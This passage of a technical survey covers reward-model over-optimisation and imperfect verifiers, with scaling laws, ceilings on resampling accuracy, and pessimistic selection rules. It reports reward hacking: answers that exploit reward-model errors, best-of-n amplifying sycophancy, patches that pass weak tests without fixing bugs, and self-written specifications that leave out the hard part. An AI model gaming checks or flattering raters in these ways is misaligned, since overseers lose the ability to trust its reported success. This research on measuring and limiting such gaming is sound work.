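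The amount of preference data also matters, but its effect was less regular. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Above that, all of them improved with more data, and larger models generally improved faster. Extra passes over the same data barely helped. Random guessing gives a test loss of 0.693. One pass over 2,000 comparisons reduced the loss to 0.686, four passes reduced it to 0.684, and one pass over 8,000 comparisons reduced it to 0.655. The researchers warn that the threshold may be the same for all model sizes only in their setup, because this result contradicted some of OpenAI's other internal findings.

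They also found weak evidence that a reward model's loss on test comparisons predicts how well it withstands optimisation, whatever mix of model size and training data produced that loss.

Gao and colleagues compared language models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters and found that size made little difference to over-optimisation. The larger model started with better answers and gained less from optimisation, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between its proxy and gold scores was nearly the same. They had expected a stronger model to exploit the reward model sooner. They tested only two sizes, and neither model was capable of deliberate manipulation, so the result is a poor guide to what much stronger models would do.

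### Comparing best-of-n with reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning leads to a larger KL divergence from the initial model than best-of-n does, partly because it changes the model a little at each step, building on the previous step. Without a KL penalty, the divergence grows roughly with the square of the number of steps.

Gao and colleagues found that the gold-score curves for best-of-n and reinforcement learning looked much more alike when compared at equal proxy scores instead of equal KL divergence. Reinforcement learning had a lower gold score at first but reached a higher peak than best-of-n. Adding a KL penalty did not improve the gold score at a given KL divergence.

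Stiennon and colleagues had already found similar evidence with human raters, who judged summaries from best-of-n and reinforcement learning to be of similar quality when their average reward was the same. This held although reinforcement learning had moved further from the starting model. The proxy score is therefore a better scale than KL for comparing the two methods, if both use the same reward model.

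### How much gain the data can support

Gao and colleagues did not find a clean law for how the curve depends on the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, supply one. If M is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model and K is the KL budget, the attainable gain grows roughly as

√min(log M, K)

The smaller of the two quantities sets the limit, because the model needs both data that can identify good answers and a KL budget large enough to let it act on that data.

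The law comes from a simplified model of alignment. There is a large universe of possible responses, whose true rewards are independent draws from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. Each prompt makes a random fraction p of them admissible. The developer gathers M comparisons before knowing which prompt will arrive, and then has to choose an admissible response. Aouad and colleagues prove that the average gain over the reference model can never exceed

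σ × √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

The KL part of the proof starts from a reference model that chooses independently of the rewards, so the reward of its choice follows the bell curve. High rewards are rare under this curve, and an optimised model must make them more common to raise the average. Shifting the whole curve upwards does this with the smallest KL divergence from the reference model, which is g²/2 nats for a shift of g standard deviations. A gain of two standard deviations therefore needs at least 2 nats, and a gain of four needs at least 8. Equivalently, a divergence of K nats allows a gain of at most √(2K) standard deviations.

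The data part of the proof uses the fact that M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses. The data contain no information about any other response, so choosing one of the others gives an average reward. The compared responses include at most about 2pM admissible ones, and the best possible policy would choose the top one. The highest of N draws from a bell curve is on average at most √(2 log N) standard deviations above the mean, which is why the bound has log M under a square root. The bound holds however the developer turns the comparisons into a score.

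This limit rises slowly with the number of comparisons. If 1% of responses are admissible for each prompt, a million comparisons support a gain of at most 4.45 standard deviations, and ten million support a gain of at most 4.94.

Aouad and colleagues also show that a policy can come close to the bound. They pick about √(2M) responses and compare every pair to get a complete ranking. For each prompt, the policy draws about e^K admissible responses at random from this ranking and returns the highest-ranked one. This is essentially best-of-n, and it uses at most K nats. As K and the amount of relevant data grow, the gain approaches σ√(2 × min(K, log(p√(2M)))). For a fixed p and very large M, that is within a factor of √2 of the upper bound. If the comparisons contain random errors, the policy can rank responses by how often they win, and the gain follows the same growth law once there is enough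 data.

The law describes a ceiling on true reward but does not by itself predict a fall. The proxy score in this construction is the expected true reward given the data. Any policy's expected proxy score therefore equals its expected true reward, so optimising the proxy cannot make answers worse on average. A fall like the one Gao and colleagues measured must come from a trained reward model that departs from this ideal.

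### Testing the law on trained reward models

Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter reward model from Nvidia's Nemotron family as the gold model, and Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters as proxies. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model wrote 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts from a public chatbot-comparison site, and the gold model compared them in 300 pairs per prompt. The researchers varied M from 600 to 300,000.

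They then drew 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts, ran best-of-n for n up to 8,192 (about 8 nats), and recorded the highest average gold score each proxy reached. They also tested exponential reweighting, which makes high-scoring responses more probable, as an ideal form of KL-penalised reinforcement learning would. The table shows how well four growth laws fitted the peaks in four of their ten settings. A value of 1 is a perfect fit.

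| Proxy | Labels | Method | √log M | log M | √M | M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | exact | best-of-n | 0.992 | 0.990 | 0.803 | 0.571 |
| 0.6B | noisy | best-of-n | 0.951 | 0.954 | 0.775 | 0.537 |
| 1.7B | noisy | best-of-n | 0.963 | 0.957 | 0.743 | 0.511 |
| 4B | exact | reweighting | 0.970 | 0.963 | 0.721 | 0.476 |

To make the noisy labels, the researchers drew each preference at random from the Bradley–Terry probabilities, which changed about a third of the labels. With these labels, log M fitted the smallest proxy's peaks slightly better than √log M, but the difference was not statistically significant. With exact labels, √log M fitted the peaks significantly better for the two larger proxies but not for the smallest.

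The experiments rule out growth proportional to M or √M much more firmly than they distinguish √log M from log M. Log M only doubles between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, and over that range √log M is nearly linear in log M. Each fit also had a free constant, so the data support the shape of the curve but not the exact bound.

Aouad and colleagues increased the number of comparisons, M, by adding prompts with 300 comparisons each, so the smallest dataset covered two prompts and the largest covered 1,000. The number of training updates also grew, from one to 500, because training made a single pass over the data in batches of 600. More comparisons on the same few prompts might therefore help less than the law suggests.

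The theory also describes the results only loosely. In the simplified model, comparisons give no information about responses that were not compared. This would mean no gain on the 128 test prompts, because all of their responses were new. The reward models did generalise, so the "responses" in the theory are better understood as kinds of answer that recur across prompts. The bell-curve assumption was also only approximate, since gold scores for all four prompts that the researchers examined had a longer tail on the low side.

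The KL budget should grow only with log M, so ten times as many comparisons justify at most about 2.3 extra nats. In best-of-n, KL also grows with log n, so 2.3 extra nats correspond to about ten times as many samples. Under the construction that nearly attains the bound, the data support only half as many extra nats, or about three times as many samples.

The rule does not give a starting value, because nobody knows p for a real reward model. The reported fits also cover the peak's height, not its location, so the advice about K rests mainly on theory. A developer could use the rule to adjust a budget that worked for a smaller dataset, but would still have to check the new budget.

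### A gold model is not a person

Choi, Nam and Lee (2026), in *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*, tested a similar formula against human ratings. They used existing collections of summaries, translations and stories that several people had rated. To imitate optimisation, they gave more weight to items with high proxy scores, without generating any new text. The proxy was one rater's score or, in another test, a GPT-4o judge's, and the other human ratings served as true quality. They estimated two coefficients from 30% of the items and predicted the gain on the remaining 70% as

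gain = A√KL + B × KL

This has the same form as Gao and colleagues' law for best-of-n, with A in place of α and B in place of −β. At a KL divergence of 0.10, the average gain on the summaries was 0.215 rating points, and the average error of the prediction was 0.017, or 0.031 without the B term. With the GPT-4o judge as proxy, the gain was 0.068 and the error was 0.012.

The coefficient A equals √2 times the correlation between proxy score and human rating, multiplied by the standard deviation of the human ratings. If that standard deviation is one, A = 1 requires a correlation of about 0.71, which a scorer has when its noise has the same variance as true quality. The correlation alone does not determine B, so two proxies that correlate equally well with human ratings can still become less useful at different rates as optimisation gets stronger.

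This evidence covers only the beginning of the curve. Choi and colleagues checked their predictions mainly up to 0.10 nats, and best-of-2 already reaches about 0.19. Of the 2,101 best-of-n cases they examined, four fell within that range. They also prove that almost any proxy would produce a curve of this form near the starting point, so the good fit there does not confirm that the parabola continues to a peak. Human evidence that true quality eventually falls still comes mainly from older experiments, such as those of Stiennon and colleagues.

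Gao et al. and Aouad et al. both measured how far a proxy departs from another reward model, the gold model. Aouad et al. leave tests with human preferences to future work. A gold model also has errors. On the riddle about holes and water, it scored "pothole" above the correct answer, "sponge", so best-of-30,000 counted as an improvement over best-of-10 on that prompt.

Errors that the proxy and gold models share are a more serious problem, because optimisation can exploit them without lowering the gold score. Gao and colleagues name correlation between reward models as one reason their results might not transfer to real settings. Their proxies and gold model all used the GPT-3 architecture. Aouad and colleagues used proxies and a gold model from different families, which may reduce the shared errors but does not remove them.

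Neither experiment measures the effect of mistakes in human judgement. Raters sometimes choose an answer that only appears to be what they want. Gao and colleagues give the example of a robot hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it were grasping a ball. A gold model trained on such choices would score these answers highly, so the mistake would be counted as true quality.

Best-of-n can magnify a mistake of this kind, as it does with flattery. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proves that best-of-n makes an undesirable behaviour more common if it is over-represented among the highest-scoring answers. Suppose 5% of a model's answers flatter the user, but the share is 20% at every score level within the top 1%. Best-of-1,000 almost always returns an answer from that top 1%, so about 20% of its answers would be flattering. If the raters behind the gold model also liked flattery,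 the gold score would rise along with the proxy score, and the experiment would show no over-optimisation.

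## How far can repeated sampling go when a pass/fail checker makes mistakes?

A test suite, a proof checker or an LLM judge asked for a yes or no returns pass or fail instead of a graded score. The simplest way to use such a checker is resampling, which means drawing answers from the model until the checker accepts one and returning that answer. More draws make it more likely that some answer passes, but they do not make a passing answer more likely to be right.

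### The ceiling

Take a single problem, and let p be the chance that one answer is right. The checker accepts a share T of right answers (its true-positive rate) and a share F of wrong ones (its false-positive rate). A single draw is then both right and accepted with probability pT, and both wrong and accepted with probability (1 − p)F. Earlier rejections do not affect the next draw, so the first accepted answer is a random pick from all the answers the checker would accept. The chance that it is right is

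ceiling = pT / (pT + (1 − p)F)

Suppose each sample has a 40% chance of being correct (p = 0.4), and the checker passes 90% of correct answers (T = 0.9) and 10% of wrong ones (F = 0.1). The chance that a sample is correct and passes is then 0.36, and the chance that it is wrong and passes is 0.06. Six out of seven accepted answers are therefore correct, or about 86%, no matter how many samples are drawn.

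*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) gives the accuracy when the system stops after N attempts and fails if the checker has accepted none of them. Accuracy is the ceiling multiplied by 1 − (1 − s)ᴺ, where s is the chance that the checker accepts a given attempt, here 0.42. This gives 36% after one attempt, 80% after five and 85% after ten. The chance that at least one of ten attempts is right is 99.4%, so nearly all the remaining failures come from the checker.

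The formula is equivalent to multiplying the odds that an answer is right by T/F. In the example, this turns odds of 2 to 3 into 6 to 1. The ceiling is lowest on the hardest problems, which most need repeated attempts. If the model solves a problem only 1% of the time, the same checker gives a ceiling of 8%.

### Weak models and weak tests

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, measured this ceiling on HumanEval and MBPP, two sets of short programming tasks. They used the original tests as the checker, and counted an answer as right only if it also passed the many additional tests in extended versions of the benchmarks. For example, one task asks for the positive numbers in a list. A model's program also rounded them down to whole numbers, but it passed the original tests because they contained only whole numbers.

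Weaker models had a larger share of wrong answers among those that passed the original tests. For some models, the ceiling was lower than GPT-4o's accuracy on a single attempt, so no amount of resampling would have let them match it.

Stroebl and colleagues use "false-positive rate" for the share of accepted answers that are wrong, whereas F is the share of wrong answers that are accepted. Their rate falls as models get stronger, but Iyengar found that F rose across 17 models on HumanEval, from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o. The two findings are compatible because a strong model gives few wrong answers. If the weak model is right 10% of the time, the strong one is right 85% of the time, and every right answer passes, these values of F mean that about 12% of the weak model's accepted answers are wrong, against 5% of the strong model's.

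The models in the 2024 experiments are now old, but later work has found the same weakness in tests for much harder tasks. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real issues from open-source software projects. In *SWE-Proof*, Ma, Mikek and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.8 write patches for these issues, and 85.0% passed the hidden tests. Nearly a third of those patches then failed an audit in which a language model wrote new tests to distinguish each patch from the developers' own fix, leaving 58.2% of all patches that passed both. *Probe to Generate* (2026) gives an example from the web framework Django, where a patch can pass every developer test without fixing a URL-handling function, because the tests never run that function.

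Stricter tests can also reject good patches. *SWE-ABS* (2026) describes a method that adds tests for code the original tests never reach and for plausible but incorrect patches. According to *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026), the strengthened tests rejected 2,184 of 11,041 patches that had passed before. In 53 of the 500 tasks, however, the first version of the new tests depended on incidental behaviour of the reference patch, and the developers had to revise or remove those tests. Tests like these reduce T as well as F, so the ceiling rises only if F falls by a larger factor.

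### When a wrong answer costs more than no answer

A hidden bug can do more harm than reporting that no solution was found. Stroebl and colleagues gave a right answer a reward of 1, no answer 0, and a wrong answer a penalty between 0 and 8. With a penalty of 4, the best number of attempts to allow was five or fewer for all four Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models they examined, even though sampling itself carried no penalty.

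This happens because tasks differ in difficulty. If the checker has rejected several answers, the task is probably a hard one, and the next answer it accepts is more likely to be wrong. Stroebl and colleagues illustrate this with a simple model based on Llama 3.1 8B. In it, 58% of tasks are easy and the model answers them correctly 87% of the time. The rest are hard, with a success rate of 13%. The checker accepts every right answer and a quarter of the wrong ones. Those values give the following probabilities:

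| Attempt | Chance of reaching it | Returns a right answer | Returns a wrong answer | Wrong share of accepted answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 55.9% | 11.0% | 16% |
| 2 | 33.1% | 8.5% | 6.1% | 42% |
| 3 | 18.4% | 2.8% | 3.9% | 58% |
| 4 | 11.7% | 1.6% | 2.5% | 62% |

If the penalty for a wrong answer equals the reward for a right one, the third attempt loses more than it gains, so the best limit is two attempts. If the penalty is twice the reward, the best limit is one, and if it is ten times the reward, it is better not to try at all. With no penalty, extra attempts always help a little.

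For Code Llama, the share of accepted answers that were wrong rose slowly, so many more attempts were worthwhile when the penalty was small. Stroebl and colleagues could not explain why the models differed. The general pattern has also held in mathematics. In *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026), human experts re-marked answers that an automatic verifier had accepted. Accepted answers were wrong more often on problems that had needed more attempts, and LLM judges underestimated the error rate.

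### Asking the checker again

Some systems use extra computation for checking as well as sampling. In *Sample, Scrutinize and Scale*, Zhao, Awasthi and Gollapudi (2025) had a model verify its own randomly sampled answers and found that performance kept improving as they scaled this up. This is consistent with the ceiling, because more thorough checking can change T and F. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025), which covers 37 models, found that verification was more effective when the checker came from a different model family.

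An LLM judge may give a different verdict each time, so one can call it several times and follow the majority. Iyengar shows that this lowers the ceiling exactly when it increases F by a larger factor than T. His example again has p = 0.4:

- Nine in ten right answers pass every call and the rest pass none, so T is 0.9 however often one asks.
- Six in ten wrong answers are convincing and pass a call 75% of the time. The others pass 5% of the time. For a single call, F = 0.6 × 0.75 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.47.

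One call gives a ceiling of 0.36 / (0.36 + 0.282), or 56.1%. As the number of calls grows, the majority vote comes to accept every convincing wrong answer and reject all the others, so F rises towards 0.6 and the ceiling falls towards 0.36 / (0.36 + 0.36), or 50%. Most of the drop comes early, with the ceiling at 54.1% for three calls and 51.3% for nine.

Majority voting causes the problem because it turns a 75% chance of acceptance into near certainty. Requiring all three calls to accept would raise the ceiling in this example to 70%. Majority voting can help even when F rises. If every right answer passes a call 60% of the time, adding calls raises T from 0.6 to 1 and the ceiling from 46.0% to 52.6%.

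Iyengar looked for both effects in published verdicts from eight LLM judges on answers by Llama 3.1 70B. On the competition problems in MATH-500, a third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the judges. Replacing one call with a majority vote of nine raised F from 0.507 to 0.534 and T from 0.931 to 0.955. This lowered the ceiling on 61% of the problems, but the average ceiling stayed at about 72% and actual accuracy barely changed, so the extra calls mostly did little good. On the graduate-level science questions in GPQA, nine calls cut F by a quarter and raised T by 7%, and accuracy with 64 samples improved by 4.8 points. The large drop in the worked example is possible, but the MATH-500 judges produced nothing close to it.

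### Dividing a fixed budget

Because the benefit of extra checking varies so much, Iyengar advises measuring it before deciding how to divide a budget. A developer labels a small pilot sample, typically 8 to 64 answers per task, as right or wrong and records whether the checker passed each answer. The method, called SPLIT, uses this data to estimate how difficulty varies between tasks, how often the checker errs, and how much different models tend to fail on the same tasks. It then predicts the accuracy of each possible way to divide the budget between models, samples and checks, and picks the one with the highest prediction.

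On new tasks across seven benchmarks, the best version of SPLIT for each setting came within 0.02 to 0.65 points of the best split in hindsight. Every fixed rule lost at least 2.5 points in at least one setting. For example, always using the strongest model lost about 12 points on MATH with a simulated checker, because small budgets were too small for even one of its answers. Using nine judge calls per answer was never the best choice.

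With coding agents on SWE-bench Verified, how strict the verifier should be depended on the number of attempts. With one attempt, submitting the patch unchecked solved 32.5% of the issues. Submitting it only if an LLM verifier gave it at least a 50% chance of being right solved 25.1%, because the verifier rejected correct patches and there was no second attempt. SPLIT used no verifier for one attempt, a lenient threshold for two, and a stricter one for four or more.

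A pass/fail system can also stop sampling at the first accepted answer, since later samples cannot improve on it. In simulations on programming-contest problems, stopping early left 5% to 25% of the sampling budget unused, with about the same accuracy. Using the rest on unsolved problems raised accuracy by about half a point.

The method depends on a pilot that resembles the tasks and models in actual use. Iyengar's results on F show why a new model needs a new pilot. The method's predictions of absolute accuracy were also less reliable than its choices. When the system picked patches by highest verifier score, a simple fitted curve predicted accuracy better than the method did.

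### Why accuracy levels off instead of falling

Resampling against a fixed pass/fail checker can never reduce accuracy, whereas best-of-n with a graded reward model can. With a pass/fail checker, all accepted answers count equally, and the standard is the same for the thousandth sample as for the first. With a graded score, each extra sample makes the selection stricter.

Suppose the checker in the opening example also scores answers, and one answer in a hundred is wrong but gets the highest score. If none of the samples is such an answer, the checker picks at random among the accepted answers. Returning the top-scoring answer is then right 79% of the time with ten samples and 32% with a hundred, and its accuracy falls towards zero as the number of samples grows. Ignoring the scores and choosing any accepted answer keeps accuracy at about 86%.

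Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *ROC-n-reroll*, show how the two cases are related. A threshold turns a score into a pass/fail checker, and each threshold has its own T and F. As the threshold rises, the accuracy of resampling approaches the same limit that best-of-n approaches as n grows. That limit depends on the ratio T/F among the very highest scores. Dorner and colleagues prove that accuracy at small budgets generally cannot predict accuracy at large ones, because a small number of samples reveals little about this ratio. In one of their experiments, different verifiers gave similar results on a maths question at small budgets but diverged at larger ones.

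Whether to use the scores therefore depends on how well they work in practice, which varied by benchmark in Iyengar's data. Choosing the answer with the highest combined score from a set of verifiers reached 86% to 93% on MATH-500, compared with about 81% using the judges' verdicts. On GPQA it reached about 43%, while a single judge call reached 46% to 49%.

### Sound checkers

A checker is sound if it never accepts a wrong answer. F is then zero, and the ceiling is 100% as long as the model sometimes gives a right answer that the checker accepts. Rejecting right answers only increases the number of samples needed. Suppose a model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts and the checker accepts 90% of right answers (T = 0.9). With a sound checker, it takes about 1,100 samples on average to get an accepted answer, which is certain to be right. With F = 0.1, the accepted answer would be right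 less than 1% of the time. Even with F = 0.001, it would be right only 47% of the time.

Formal proof checkers such as Lean come closest to this ideal. If the user forbids unfinished steps and extra axioms, Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows. But it does not check whether the formal statement means what its author intended. *ProofVMM* (Mickus and Petkevičius, 2026) gives the example of an inequality about any two non-negative numbers. Someone who formalises it only for numbers of at least 1 can get a valid proof of a weaker claim. Lean's conventions can also change a statement's meaning. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) points out that 2/0 equals 0 in Lean, and so does 2 − 3 for natural numbers.

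Mickus and Petkevičius audited ten projects from a campaign to formalise faster ways of multiplying integers. Five were labelled "Proved" and had no unfinished parts, but only three of these established the full claim. The other two covered special cases with fixed numbers. *AI4SLT* (2026), which describes a Lean library for statistical learning theory, reports three faulty statements that survived several rounds of AI review before a human caught them by constructing counterexamples. It recommends that people review every statement before anyone tries to prove it.

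The same problem arises in software. In Ma and colleagues' experiments, Claude Opus 4.8 solved about 95% of the issues when it was given a correct formal specification. When it had to write its own, it did no better than with no specification. Only 56% of the specifications it wrote passed an audit by language models, and the rest usually left out part of what the issue required.

If the specification is fixed and wrong, more samples only produce more proofs of the wrong property. If the model writes the specification as well as the proof, resampling until the proof passes favours specifications that are easy to prove, including ones that leave out the difficult part. The ceiling formula then applies, with F as the chance that a faulty specification comes with a valid proof.

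## Can the selection rule be changed so that extra samples do no harm?

A pass/fail checker keeps extra samples from doing harm, but it discards the information in a graded score. Researchers have proposed rules that keep the score but limit how extreme the choice can become, so that quality levels off as samples are added.

In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) worked out how well any selection rule could do. In their setting, a rule can use answers sampled from the reference model, each answer's probability under that model, and its score from an imperfect reward model, but not its true quality.

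### Error, coverage and regret

The analysis takes one prompt at a time and puts proxy scores and true quality on the same scale, here from 0 to 1. It uses three quantities:

- Regret is the average quality of a comparison policy minus the average quality of the answers the rule returns. The comparison policy can be any way of answering that one would like to match, such as always giving a right answer.
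- The error ε is the root-mean-square gap between score and quality over the reference model's answers.
- The coverage coefficient C measures how rarely the reference model gives the comparison policy's answers. For each answer, divide its probability under the comparison policy by its probability under the reference model, then average this ratio over the comparison policy's answers.

If the comparison policy always gives the same answer, and the reference model gives that answer 10% of the time, C is 10. A large C means poor coverage.

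Huang and colleagues prove that, up to constant factors and once N is large enough for the prompt, best-of-n has

regret ≤ C × log(1/ε) / N + √(N × ε²)

The first term reflects the risk that none of the N samples is as good as the comparison policy's answers. The second term comes from the reward model's errors. Best-of-n can make an answer at most N times as probable, so the mean squared error over the selected answers can be up to N times ε², and the average error can be up to √N times ε.

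With C = 10 and ε = 0.01, and with the constants dropped, the formula gives:

| N | Missing good answers | Exploiting errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.46 | 0.10 | 0.56 |
| 440 | 0.10 | 0.21 | 0.31 |
| 2,000 | 0.02 | 0.45 | 0.47 |
| 10,000 | 0.005 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Even a very accurate scorer can come close to a regret of 1, the worst possible on this scale. Suppose a reward model scores every answer exactly, except for a worthless one that appears on average once in 10,000 samples and gets the top score. The model's ε is only 0.01, but best-of-10,000 returns the worthless answer 63% of the time.

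The bound allows for the worst possible placement of the errors. With ε = 0.1, the bound is at least 1 for every N, although best-of-n often works well with scorers no better than that. The formula is more useful for showing how regret scales than for predicting its size.

### One number for two jobs

Even with the best N, the regret bound for best-of-n shrinks only as ε^(2/3). Huang and colleagues also prove that, in the worst case, no rule can get regret below a quarter of √(C × ε²), which shrinks in proportion to ε. Cutting the reward model's error to a thousandth would lower that limit a thousandfold, but would lower the best-of-n bound only about a hundredfold. In the example, √(C × ε²) is 0.03, against 0.31 for best-of-n with the best N. Tuning N more carefully can't close this gap in general, because for every N there is a case in which best-of-n does at least as badly as the ε^(2/3)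 bound, up to constant and logarithmic factors.

N sets both how many answers the rule examines and how strongly it favours the top of the ranking, so a developer who searches more widely because good answers are rare must also trust the highest scores more. The best N also differs between prompts. By the same formula, it is about 150 for a prompt with C = 2 and about 2,000 for one with C = 100, and the developer does not know C for either.

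However, best-of-n nearly reaches the limit if the comparison policy never raises an answer's probability by a factor much larger than the average ratio C. Tasks with only right and wrong answers meet this condition. If the reference model is right 10% of the time, a policy that returns only that model's right answers, in the same proportions, makes each of them ten times as probable.

The condition fails when a policy's advantage lies partly in very rare answers. Suppose that 1% of the time the policy gives a brilliant answer that the reference model gives once in 100,000 samples, and otherwise it answers as the reference model does. The average ratio is only about 11, but the brilliant answer's ratio is 1,000. Best-of-n needs thousands of samples to find that answer, and drawing that many for every other prompt exposes those answers to the scorer's rarest errors.

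### Separating search from restraint

Huang and colleagues propose a rule called InferenceTimePessimism, which has a second setting, β, for restraint. It works in three steps:

1. Draw N answers and score them.
2. Give each answer a weight of (score − λ)/β, or zero if that is negative. Choose the cut-off λ so that the weights average 1. Sorting the scores makes this quick to compute.
3. Draw answers again and accept each with a probability equal to its weight divided by the largest weight any score could earn. Return the first accepted answer. If the rule accepts none of N answers, return one more random draw.

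An answer's weight is the factor by which the rule multiplies its probability. Suppose scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and β = 0.02. The cut-off is then 0.8, so the rule never returns an answer from the bottom four-fifths. An answer that scores 0.9 becomes five times as probable, and one that scores 1 becomes ten times as probable. On average, the rule accepts one answer in ten. Drawing a million samples would make the estimate of the cut-off more precise, but it would not raise the maximum weight above ten.

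These weights maximise the average score minus β times the χ² divergence from the reference model, a penalty that earlier work had used in training. Here the χ² divergence equals (C − 1)/2, with C calculated for the rule's own answers. The scorer's average error over any policy's answers is at most √(C × ε²), so penalising a larger C also penalises a larger possible error.

A KL penalty would instead make the weights grow exponentially with the score. Rejection sampling with these weights could take around e^(1/β) draws, while the χ² version needs around 1/β. For β = 0.1, that is about 22,000 draws compared with about 10.

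The guarantee, again up to constants, is

regret ≤ √(C × ε²) + β × C + ε²/β

The middle term is the loss from too much caution, and the last is the loss from too little. Setting β to ε/√C makes them equal. With C = 10 and ε = 0.01, β is about 0.003 and each of the three terms is 0.03, for a total of 0.09. Reaching this guarantee takes a few thousand samples, and drawing more does not weaken it.

If quality starts above the guaranteed level, it can still fall as N grows, but not below that level. The developer also has to choose β without knowing C or ε. Huang and colleagues argue that this is still an improvement, since the developer can tune β on its own and set N as high as the compute budget allows.

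### Maths and science questions

The experiments used primary-school maths problems from Cobbe and colleagues' GSM8K set, harder problems from MATH, and college mathematics and chemistry questions from MMLU. A language model wrote about 20,000 answers to each question. The researchers then repeatedly drew samples from this pool and compared best-of-8,192 with the pessimistic rule, which had the same sample budget and used the β that worked best.

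The table shows the relative change in accuracy, compared with a single answer, for the language model Mistral-7B and four reward models.

| Reward model | GSM8K, pessimistic rule | GSM8K, best-of-8,192 | MATH, pessimistic rule | MATH, best-of-8,192 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OASST (1.4B) | +4.2% | −12.1% | +10.3% | −20.1% |
| Gemma-RM (2B) | +25.4% | +22.5% | +46.2% | +47.5% |
| Llama-RM (3B) | +57.3% | +58.3% | +129.6% | +133.1% |
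| ArmoRM (8B) | +53.2% | +63.7% | +91.4% | +102.1% |

With OASST, the weakest reward model, best-of-8,192 made answers worse than no selection, while the pessimistic rule produced a small gain. The two rules were close with Gemma-RM and Llama-RM, and best-of-n did clearly better with ArmoRM on GSM8K. Phi-3-Mini, a smaller model, showed the same pattern on GSM8K with smaller differences. The pessimistic rule gained 0.9% with OASST and 12.4% with ArmoRM, while best-of-n lost 5.6% with OASST and gained 13.1% with ArmoRM.

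The comparison gave the pessimistic rule an advantage, because the researchers tuned β but kept N at 8,192. Huang and colleagues report that best-of-n with a well-chosen N performed about as well. They attribute this to the tasks being marked right or wrong, the exceptional case in which best-of-n is nearly optimal. They expect a larger difference where quality comes in degrees, such as when graders mark a whole proof and not just its final answer. Their one test of this kind used 128 chat prompts with GPT-4o mini as the judge, and its results were too noisy to separate the methods.

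A rule that limits the influence of high scores can also do worse than best-of-n when the scorer is good. On one GSM8K problem, ArmoRM gave its highest scores only to right answers. Best-of-n with enough samples would always solve that problem, whereas the more cautious rule would sometimes return a wrong answer.

### Counting wins instead of points

In *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, Sriraman and Block (2026) dispute the idea that best-of-n is suboptimal. Block was also an author of the earlier paper. They argue that average quality is the wrong measure for most chat and writing tasks, where nobody observes a true quality score and people only say which of two answers they prefer.

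They measure success by win rate, the chance that the selected answer is truly better than a fresh draw from the reference model, with ties counting half. They measure the reward model's error by the pairwise error q, which is how often it ranks two of the reference model's answers in the wrong order. Multiplying every score by ten changes ε but not q or the answers best-of-n selects.

For some combination of rewards and comparison policy, every selection rule has a regret in win rate of at least about

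the smallest value, over all M, of M × q + excess(M)

Suppose a rule can make each answer at most M times as probable as it is under the reference model. Then excess(M) is the share of the comparison policy's probability that the rule cannot match. If the policy always gives the same answer, and the reference model gives that answer 10% of the time, the excess is zero when M is 10 or more. With q = 0.001, the limit is then at most about 0.01. Sriraman and Block prove that best-of-n with a well-chosen number of samples reaches the general limit up to a logarithmic factor.

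The two papers reach different conclusions because one measures average quality and the other measures win rate. Suppose 99% of a model's answers have a quality between 0 and 0.1, and the remaining 1% are brilliant and have a quality of 1. A rule that always returns the best ordinary answer beats a fresh draw from the model 99% of the time. A rule that always returns a brilliant answer wins 99.5% of the time, counting ties as half. The first rule's regret relative to the second is therefore 0.9 in average quality but only 0.005 in win rate. The earlier paper's worst cases for best-of-n involve rare, very valuable answers like these, which barely affect win rate.

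Win rate also doesn't measure how harmful an answer is, so a slightly clumsy answer and one with dangerous medical advice each count as one lost comparison. Average quality is the better measure if such differences matter, but it requires that someone can put them on a numerical scale and that the reward model is accurate on that scale. Win rate requires only that answers can be ranked, and it suits cases where they differ mainly in how much people like them. Sriraman and Block show that a small pairwise error does not guarantee a small regret in average quality.

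Their result also depends on the opponent. Popular chat benchmarks compare a model with a stronger one, not with itself. The bounds then grow by a factor of L, the largest ratio between an answer's probability under the opponent and under the reference model. For two different language models writing long answers, L could be enormous. Like the bound on average quality, this one is informative only if the reward model is very accurate. If the reward model misorders one pair in ten, M × q is 1.6 at M = 16, which is uninformative because two win rates can't differ by more than 1.

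### A random choice from the top

Best-of-n still over-optimises under this measure when N is too large, so Sriraman and Block propose a variant that draws N answers, ranks them by score, and returns one at random from the top N/M (rounded up). With M = 16 and N = 1,024, it picks from the 64 highest-scoring answers.

The defect described earlier affects 0.1% of answers and gives them the top scores, so a batch of 1,024 contains about one defective answer on average. Under top-sixteenth selection, each defective answer has a 1 in 64 chance of being chosen, so the rule returns one at most about 1.6% of the time, compared with 64% for best-of-1,024. With that example's noisy scorer, top-sixteenth selection would hold average quality at about 1.3 with either 1,000 or 10,000 samples, while best-of-n fell to −1.05 with 1,000 and −3 with 10,000.

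Sriraman and Block's rule guarantees a regret in win rate of at most M × q + excess(M) + 1/N, up to constants. Only the last term depends on N, and it shrinks as N grows. They also construct cases in which the χ² rule, even with the best β, has many times more regret than theirs. They give proofs but no experiments, and M still needs tuning. They expect best-of-n to remain the usual choice when a developer can tune N and doesn't need to keep adding samples.

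### Softer selection

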